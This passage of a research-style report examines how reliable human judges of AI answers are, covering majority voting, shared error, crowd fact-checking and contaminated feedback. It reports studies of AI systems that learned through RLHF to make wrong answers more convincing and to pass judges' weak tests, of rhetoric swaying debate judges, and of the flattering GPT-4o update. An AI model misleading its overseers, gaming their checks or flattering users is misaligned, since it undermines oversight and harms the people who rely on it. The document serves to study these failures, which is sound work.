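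Without a direct comparison of specialists and AI-assisted lay people, we can't tell how much of a pharmacist's advantage an AI assistant can replace. Recchia and colleagues' second study could provide this comparison if it added a group of practising doctors and lawyers, who would answer the questions in their own fields with the same 20 minutes and the same AI answers.

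## Do more judges cancel out each other's mistakes?

If one lay judge isn't accurate enough, a developer can ask several and take a majority vote. In the earlier price comparison, five crowdworkers who were each right 70% of the time reached 84% together, not far below a pharmacist's 90%. The 84% assumes that the crowdworkers' mistakes were independent, and the case for large pools depends mostly on whether judges' mistakes really are.

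### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1785 how the size of a group affects a majority vote. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, choose between two answers, and each has probability *p* of choosing the correct one. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* people are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. If *p* is above ½, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. If *p* is below ½, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero, and a single judge does better than any group.

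The theorem assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right and that votes are independent, so knowing that one person was right doesn't help predict whether the next will be. It also assumes that one answer is correct, so it doesn't justify deciding the tone of a medicine warning by vote.

If lay judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85%. The 25 judges would match one specialist who is right 85% of the time. At the earlier example's prices of $0.80 per lay judgement and $4 per specialist judgement, they would cost five times as much.

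If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, adding two judges to one raises accuracy to 64.8%. The verdict changes only if both new judges disagree with the first. This corrects a mistake with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4% and overturns a right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%. Later pairs work the same way but change the verdict only when a single vote separates the two sides, so each pair adds less than the one before.

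Adding less able judges can also make a group less accurate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. A majority of three specialists who are each right 85% of the time is right 94% of the time. Adding two lay judges who are each right 60% of the time lowers this to 91%, because the lay judges can side with one mistaken specialist and outvote the other two. A developer that knew which judges were specialists could give their votes more weight.

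### Shared error

People often make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about herbal remedies, and most lay judges wrongly believe that these never interact with medicines. The judges might be right 30% of the time on those questions and 67.5% of the time on the others, which still averages 60%. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the herbal questions, so a majority vote can't be right more than 80% of the time overall, however many judges vote.

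| Number of judges | Accuracy if mistakes are independent | Accuracy with the shared error | Accuracy on the herbal questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% | 8% |
| 25 | 85% | 78% | 2% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | almost 0% |

With 11 judges, the two pools perform almost equally well, so a developer who tested a panel of that size could easily expect 101 judges to reach 98%. The size of the majority wouldn't reveal the problem either, because about two thirds of the judges pick the right answer on most questions and 70% pick the wrong answer on the herbal ones.

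A weak correlation between judges' mistakes is enough to produce this ceiling. Two judges from the second pool agree on 56.5% of questions, whereas they would agree on 52% if their mistakes were independent. The correlation between whether one judge is right and whether the other is right is only about 0.09.

Shared error can even make a crowd worse than its average member. If people know 40% of the answers for certain and are right 40% of the time on the others, one person scores 64% on average, while the majority vote of a very large group scores 40%.

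Keeping judges apart does not make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never meet still share evidence, concepts and methods, and sometimes conditions such as heat or noise. Judges of an AI answer also share the answer itself. If it cites a trial of a double dose of a drug but omits that everyone in the trial was young and healthy, a hundred judges who read nothing else will all be missing that fact.

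Specialists have this problem too. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors and the members of many expert panels depend on a single body of evidence. If ten pharmacists look up a dose in the same reference book and the book has a misprint, they may all approve the wrong dose.

One way to defend Condorcet's theorem is to apply it separately to questions on which judges have the same evidence and background beliefs. Votes on the herbal questions, for example, are independent of each other, but the judges are right only 30% of the time on them, so the theorem now predicts that a large group will be wrong. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension, because accounting for more shared influences makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that most people are right in every case.

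When judges share influences, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches a limit as the number of judges grows. The limit is the share of questions on which those influences favour the right answer, plus half the share on which they favour neither. Adding judges cannot raise this limit, but a developer can raise it by changing what judges know, for example by showing them who took part in the trial, or by recruiting people who learned about medicines from different sources.

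### Diversity against ability

If similar judges make the same mistakes, a varied group might do better than a group of the most able individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their evidence was a computer model in which a team of randomly chosen problem-solvers beat a team of the best ones.

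*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 2,000 possible answers arranged in a ring, each given a random value from 1 to 100. Every solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 12, 4 and 5 first checked the answer 12 places ahead and moved there if the value was higher. It then tried steps of 4 and 5, and kept going until no step led to a higher value. In a team of nine, each solver started where the previous one had stopped.

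Random teams reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals did worse as a team because they were alike. In one run, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that it was false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her example, each face of a die stands for one of six solvers, and each roll adds a solver to the group. After 50 rolls, the group will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best answer because the theorem assumes they can. Picking the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls instead will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver. That solver sometimes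 fails, and the theorem assumes that copies do no better than the original. The mixed group therefore does better, but an employer's 50 best applicants would not be identical.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation. When she picked the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random team. She concluded that randomness explained the original result, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm.

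Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's mathematical objections were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", but saw value in her point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, rejected that point too. The dispute is about how to measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure treats the step lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built non-random teams that covered as many different steps as possible, and these teams beat the random ones.

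Their result answers Thompson's point about randomness, but Grim and colleagues also found that teams of the best individuals can beat random teams. With purely random values, a solver that did best on one problem had no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers were just lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring answers similar in value, skill carried over between problems. Past a certain level of similarity, teams of the best individuals narrowly beat random teams (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random teams could do better again if solvers had a wider choice of steps.

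*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) drops the copies, keeps a similar framework and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but concludes that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when.

A more basic reason not to use the model to choose judges is that people who met its assumptions would already be perfect judges of which answer is better. Among the assumptions Romaniega lists, every solver values answers in the same way and never replaces an answer with a worse one. The model is about finding good answers, so it is more relevant to searching an AI system's work for faults than to choosing judges. One person with an unusual background may notice a fault that everyone else can confirm once they see it. An unusual background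 is much less likely to help when the group votes on a dose that none of its members understands.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated groups that used clues to choose between two options, which is closer to judging. It identified some conditions that favour diversity and others that favour ability. It also cites earlier evidence that diversity matters more for estimating a quantity, and ability more for solving hard technical problems.

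### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared lay people's ratings of news articles with those of professional fact-checkers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, while three professionals researched the same 207 articles. The average rating from a small group of lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another.

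This is a good result for a cheap method, although the professionals often disagreed with each other, which made them easier to match. The political balance may have helped because Democrats' and Republicans' biases can cancel out, though a false belief that both hold would remain.

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found crowds less reliable. Lay people and professionals judged 135 popular stories within three days of publication, when less evidence was available. Neither simple vote-counting nor machine learning applied to the crowd's answers was as accurate as the professionals. Both methods worked best when the researchers used only people with high political knowledge. This is a reason to screen a crowd before enlarging it.

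Majority votes also leave many mistakes when lay people check AI systems, as they did on the sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence.

### Why judges disagree

Fact-checkers all try to answer the same question, but the comparisons that developers collect for RLHF mix facts with preferences, and judges often disagree about them. Ouyang and colleagues' screened labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives 76% for OpenAI's annotators and 63% for Anthropic's. The Anthropic figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who measured agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, not among the crowdworkers.

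If every comparison had one right answer and judges made their mistakes independently, 72.6% agreement would mean each judge was right about 84% of the time and a majority of five about 97% of the time. But agreement would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 16% of judges consistently wanted something different from the rest. A majority vote would then correct nothing and would remove the minority's preferences from the data.

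Averaging handles carelessness better than any other kind of inconsistency. If a few judges click at random, their votes fall on both sides, and the other judges in a larger group outvote them.

Averaging judgments helps little when a question is ambiguous, and the HealthBench physicians disagreed most often on ambiguous questions. If a patient's question about a dose can be read in more than one way, a thousand judges could tell the developer very accurately how many people read it each way, but not whether the dose is safe for that patient. Rewriting the question would cost less than hiring that many judges.

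Averaging can erase real differences in values. Suppose 60% of patients want a gentle warning and 40% want a blunt one. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of 101 randomly chosen patients will pick the gentle warning about 98% of the time. The calculation is the same as for judges who each have a 40% chance of error, but here the majority overrides a minority's preference instead of mistakes. A reward model does record the split, as a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores, but training towards the higher score still pushes the AI system towards gentle warnings for everyone.

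Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, make a similar criticism of fitting one reward model to people who judge by different standards. Using comparisons of simulated robots' movements, they trained a reward model that blends four specialised parts differently for each movement. This gave the highest average score in all three groups of tasks. However, the blend depends on the movement and not on who is judging it, so the model still gives a movement a single score when two people want different things from it.

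Developers can measure some of the inconsistency by asking the same people twice. Someone who guesses at random on a tenth of two-option questions, and on different ones each time, will contradict themselves on up to 9.5% of all the questions. If judges contradict themselves that often but disagree with one another 27% of the time, carelessness accounts for about a third of the disagreement. The rest comes from stable differences in what they know, how they read the question or what they want.

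In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people to estimate facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, but an immediate second guess gave only about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a later one gave about a third. Most of each person's error evidently persisted, so a developer who wants two estimates should usually get them from two people. Repeating a question is still a useful check on judges, including specialists such as the pathologists who often changed their diagnoses of borderline biopsies.

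### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A developer can also use disagreement to work out which judges to trust. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. For questions about whether a dose is safe, it works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each judge says "safe" when the provisional answer is "safe", and how often when it is "unsafe".
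3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that reliable judges have more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose the method ends up rating one judge as 90% reliable and two others as 60% reliable. The first calls a dose unsafe and the other two call it safe. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the dose is unsafe are

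$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.6/0.4)^2} = \frac{9}{2.25} = 4$$

That is an 80% probability, so the method's answer differs from the majority's. It can even use the judgments of someone who has confused the two buttons, because a judge who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right.

Some crowdworkers are much less reliable than others. In one dataset used in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026), 4,048 workers labelled Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, and their agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The paper's method estimates each worker's reliability while training a language model on the workers' labels. It treats every label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, with more guessing for less reliable workers. It does not need several people to label the same item, so developers can use it where majority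 voting is impossible.

On three datasets with workers of uneven quality, REALM beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The researchers had kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool. Most of their simulated tests had only one annotator per question, so they are little help in judging what happens when several judges make the same mistake on a question.

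Dawid and Skene's method fails when judges share the same errors, because it assumes that judges make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose four lay judges and a pharmacist answer 100 questions. All five are right on 80 of them. The other 20 are about herbal remedies, and on those the lay judges all say "safe" while the pharmacist correctly says "unsafe". The method starts from the majority's answers, which the lay judges match every time and the pharmacist matches 80% of the time. It therefore rates the lay judges as 100% reliable and the pharmacist as 80% reliable, when in fact the pharmacist is right every time and the lay judges are right 80% of the time. Repeating the steps doesn't change these ratings, and adding lay judges who hold the same belief increases the probability the method assigns to the wrong answer.

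The developer cannot find the mistake from the five judges' answers alone. It needs some answers from another source, such as laboratory evidence about the remedies, and it has to check the right questions. If it checked ten of the 100 questions at random, about one time in ten it would check none of the herbal ones.

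## Which judges can an AI mislead?

The lay judges in the herbal example get a fifth of the questions wrong whether or not anyone exploits this, and an AI system trained on their verdicts will copy their mistakes. Training can also cause new mistakes. Once the system has learned a style that judges like regardless of content, the judges will start to accept wrong answers they would previously have rejected.

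### How training finds a weakness

Suppose judges prefer a correct answer about a dose to a wrong one 80% of the time, and a technical-sounding answer to an equally good plain one 60% of the time. The reward-model formula used in RLHF then gives 1.39 points for being correct and 0.41 for sounding technical. A system that doesn't know the dose can still earn the 0.41, and training will push it to do so even if it has no intent to deceive. If judges have four such biases, each as strong as the one for technical-sounding answers, and the effects add up, a wrong answer that appeals to all four will beat a plain correct one 56% of the time.

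An AI can exploit a weakness in a pool of judges only if it is common in the pool. If half the judges prefer technical answers and the other half prefer plain ones by the same margin, the reward model favors neither style. A varied pool therefore protects only against habits that differ from person to person.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tried to measure this effect in 2024 with fairly skilled judges. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, checked answers about long stories and had three minutes for each answer. Ten computing or electronics students who knew the programming language checked computer programs. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong answer.

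| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase. The judges did not put in less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

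The programming result shows most clearly how training can exploit judges' habits. In a pilot, judges had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that the judges wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on those tests. The judges were misled even though they knew how to program, but Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability, so a professional engineer might have done better.

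In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also point out that the reward model in this experiment never saw the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. In the programming task, the set-up cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code for reasons unrelated to the judges. When they shortened the stories again, as in the original experiment, but kept a newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose.

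Wen and colleagues told critics that they had limited the reward model deliberately, because real judges cannot read everything either. That fairly describes some oversight, but the experiment therefore tests an extreme case, in which the system could hardly learn to be right and could increase its reward only by seeming right. The critics' objections concern why the model became misleading and do not change the finding that people accepted more of its wrong answers.

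### Rhetoric in a debate

Debate should make such tricks less effective, because an opponent can expose them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Language models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories, one arguing for the true culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used an early framing of the case, padding, faulty logic or professional jargon as a rhetorical technique. The truthful side used these techniques as often as the other side, so the researchers could separate their effect from the effect of arguing for the truth. Each of 369 people recruited through Prolific judged one debate.

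The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment cannot show which is most dangerous.

The 8.6-point average may not apply equally to both sides. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a technique, 50% when the second speaker did, and 71% when neither did. Compared with debates where neither side used a technique, the techniques helped the second speaker by about 21 points and did not help the first speaker. This pattern is uncertain because only 72 people judged the debates without techniques.

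The researchers also selected debates that were likely to show an effect. Six AI models judged each debate first, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. This probably made the effect larger than untested rhetoric would produce. Training on human verdicts would also select whatever rhetoric works, over many more attempts. But these debaters used the techniques because the researchers told them to, and it is unknown whether training would produce the same behaviour.

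Judges named the culprit correctly only about half the time, no better than chance. People with so little information are easy to mislead. In the researchers' statistical model, a technique that raises someone's chance of choosing the wrong side from 50% to 59% would raise it from 10% to 14% for someone who is otherwise 90% likely to choose the right side. If rhetoric has the same strength in the model for both people, knowing the subject would reduce the damage by more than half but not remove it.

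Liu and colleagues asked participants how often they had judged or taken part in debates, and neither kind of experience consistently improved accuracy or resistance to being misled. Familiarity with the particular technique made no difference. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not, although this is one comparison among several and could be due to chance. The researchers recorded participants' education but did not report results by education level.

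People who noticed the technique were less likely to side with the debater using it, but they were no more accurate. After giving their verdicts, 88 of the 297 people who had judged a manipulated debate correctly named the side that had used a technique. These 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but 52% of them had found the culprit, compared with 51% of the others. The side using the technique was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting it led to new mistakes. Some people may also have named that side because they had already rejected it.

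Attention to physical evidence looked more promising. People who based their verdict on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. But most of the people who relied on physical evidence had judged the two easier stories. In one of these stories, they did much better than the other judges (85% correct against 25%), but in the second they did slightly worse (63% against 76%). A developer could try asking judges to name the evidence before choosing a winner, but should test this before relying on it.

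### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside an experiment is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added an additional reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

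Before the release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some in-house testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI says that sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the testers' hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI calls them expert testers, but they were model designers who knew the company's written rules for its models, not, for example, psychologists. Their job was to judge as OpenAI would, which Coyne calls extension. Their unease is therefore weak evidence that subject specialists resist flattery better than users do.

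It is also hard to say how much user feedback contributed to the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. It says user feedback probably amplified the problem. This one case also doesn't show how far to trust testers' doubts, because OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

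The GPT-4o case shows that users can approve of an update that is bad for them. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time. A patient who hopes to hear that a double dose is fine may give a thumbs-up to an answer that says so, then feel ill hours later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users also helped to reveal the problem, because their feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release.

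Paid judges may be less exposed than users, since they usually read answers written for somebody else. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that real products have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on users' feedback, which they consider importantly different from paid judges' feedback. But the evaluators behind Anthropic's preference data also favoured answers that matched a user's beliefs. Users face a further risk when a system remembers them, because it can adapt to each person's weaknesses instead of relying on one that the whole pool shares. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

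After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block releases based on testers' judgements even when user tests look good. This gives a small group more power over a product that hundreds of millions of people use. It is a reasonable response to flattery, which users cannot reliably report, but it would be a poor rule for questions where users' preferences should count.

### Do experienced professionals resist better?

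Experiments in medicine give a better idea of how specialists respond to wrong AI advice. They study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. In the best-known of them, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded how suspicious each one looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

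A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some of the marks were false alarms that pointed to harmless features. The table compares the two experiments.

| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI alarm |
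|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. False alarms had no visible effect on how experts read the brain scans, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy on mammograms may reflect how much the right suggestions had helped, since the experiment did not compare these results with those of radiologists who saw no suggestion. The brain-scan figures for each level of experience come from only 30 readings, so they are weak evidence that experts are immune to false alarms.

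The kind of mistake may explain some of the difference. An expert can check a false alarm by looking at the place marked on the scan, but a false all-clear gives the reader nothing to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a case was clear. Eye-tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. For the same reason, a pharmacist may easily reject a false claim that two drugs interact but miss an interaction that the AI's answer leaves out. In a debate, the opposing system would have a reason to mention it.

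Other results on experience are mixed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Participants gave their own reading first, which may have limited the drop. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, found no significant difference in errors by experience. In a chest X-ray experiment cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

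Hiring people who distrust AI would not solve the problem, because they would also reject good advice, as Rahman and colleagues' sceptics did. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion.

These experiments compare more experienced professionals with less experienced ones. None included lay people, so they don't show how specialists compare with crowdworkers. The wrong advice also didn't come from a system trained to win the radiologists' approval, and advice from such a system might be harder to resist. According to the RSNA, a radiology society, one safeguard Dratsch suggests is showing how likely each AI output is to be correct. This could help against ordinary mistakes. But if the system states its own confidence and judges reward confident answers, training will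 make those statements sound confident too.

### Skill at persuading and skill at resisting

People who persuade others for a living might be well equipped to recognise the same methods in an AI system, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did not test this. It compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, all trying to persuade ordinary online participants. The participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

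AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen lay people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation on average. In a separate test with real money, canvassers raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

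The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A developer could protect judges by limiting how much a debater may write, though a strict limit might also prevent the honest side from explaining a complicated point.

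People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People's sense of having learned something was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. These results concern opinions about policy, where a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. There was also no opponent to correct false claims, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

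The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This compares the AI with human persuaders, so it does not show how much harder the informed people were to persuade overall. The effect of the AI's arguments also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a developer records a verdict as soon as the judge gives it.

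Debating experience did not protect Liu and colleagues' participants from being misled, so a developer should not hire debaters on the assumption that they will notice when an AI system is misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether champion debaters and canvassers are harder to persuade than other people.

To test specialists directly, researchers could train one copy of an AI system on pharmacists' verdicts and another on crowdworkers' verdicts, then show both groups wrong answers from both copies. Pharmacists would probably reject many of the wrong answers from the copy trained on crowdworkers' verdicts. They would find it harder to catch mistakes by the copy trained on their own verdicts, because training would have rewarded it for any mistake that pharmacists tend to miss.

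## How does feedback become contaminated?

Feedback becomes contaminated when it reflects nobody's considered opinion, because the judge clicked without reading or copied a chatbot's verdict. It also becomes contaminated when it comes from the wrong people, such as someone posing as a pharmacist or a group that has agreed in advance how to vote. A judge misled by an AI system is a different problem, since that judge has at least read the answer and formed an opinion about it.

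### Careless answers

Carelessness is mostly a problem among crowdworkers, who earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. The share is often higher in single studies. In one study for *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, 69 of 509 people failed to copy out a highlighted word. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports discarding the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers. The researchers still had to pay all of them, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33 instead of $40.98, compared with $68.75 from local students.

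Random clicks do limited harm. If a tenth of judges click at random, a 60–40 preference shows up as 59–41. Careless judges who follow a pattern can do more harm. Suppose 46% of judges prefer a new model's answers, but a tenth of the pool always picks whichever answer comes first. If the developer always shows the new model's answer first, it will seem to win with 51%. Showing the answers in random order prevents this.

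### Judges who pass the work to an AI

Crowdworkers were using language models within months of ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) used one to summarise a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at about 30% on Prolific. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing the text as an image they could not copy, cut use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Both experiments involved writing, which tempts people to use AI more than choosing between two answers does.

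In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could complete a whole survey while posing as a consistent person. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying on a commercial platform, where an agent must also build an account history and get past checks on its device and behaviour. They are right that Westwood showed what an agent can do without measuring how often people use one.

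In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They tried 12 AI-detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that few people but many agents failed. They then ran a survey on seven platforms.

| Where the respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
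|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

The gap between Prolific respondents and in-person participants could be due to chance. Some failures may come from real people who pasted in text, so the table does not show how many respondents were AI agents. But the tests may miss people who read a chatbot's verdict and then click the same option, which is the easiest way to cheat when comparing two answers.

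A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The participants had high approval ratings, which probably lowered the figures, and outsiders cannot test Prolific's detection tool. Both studies found MTurk the worst by a wide margin, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing another platform. MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

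Written answers remain more exposed to AI contamination. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen some that appeared to be written by AI. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

An AI-written verdict can be at least as good as a person's. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with the original human coders of political texts and other material more closely than crowdworkers did. But judges who consult the same chatbot also share its mistakes. Suppose 40% of a large pool copies one chatbot and the rest are right 70% of the time. Whenever the chatbot is wrong, only 42% of the votes go to the right answer, so the majority repeats the chatbot's mistake. If the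 chatbot is also the system under review, the copied verdicts are its evaluations of its own work.

On questions of value, even a sensible copied verdict is useless, because the developer wanted to know what people think. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person figure.

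### False identities and credentials

False identities matter most when a developer chooses judges for who they are, as with specialists and representative samples. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated MTurk workers who gave poor answers to surveys meant for Americans. When his team showed them pictures of objects, 96% used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he also found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale AI's platform Outlier.

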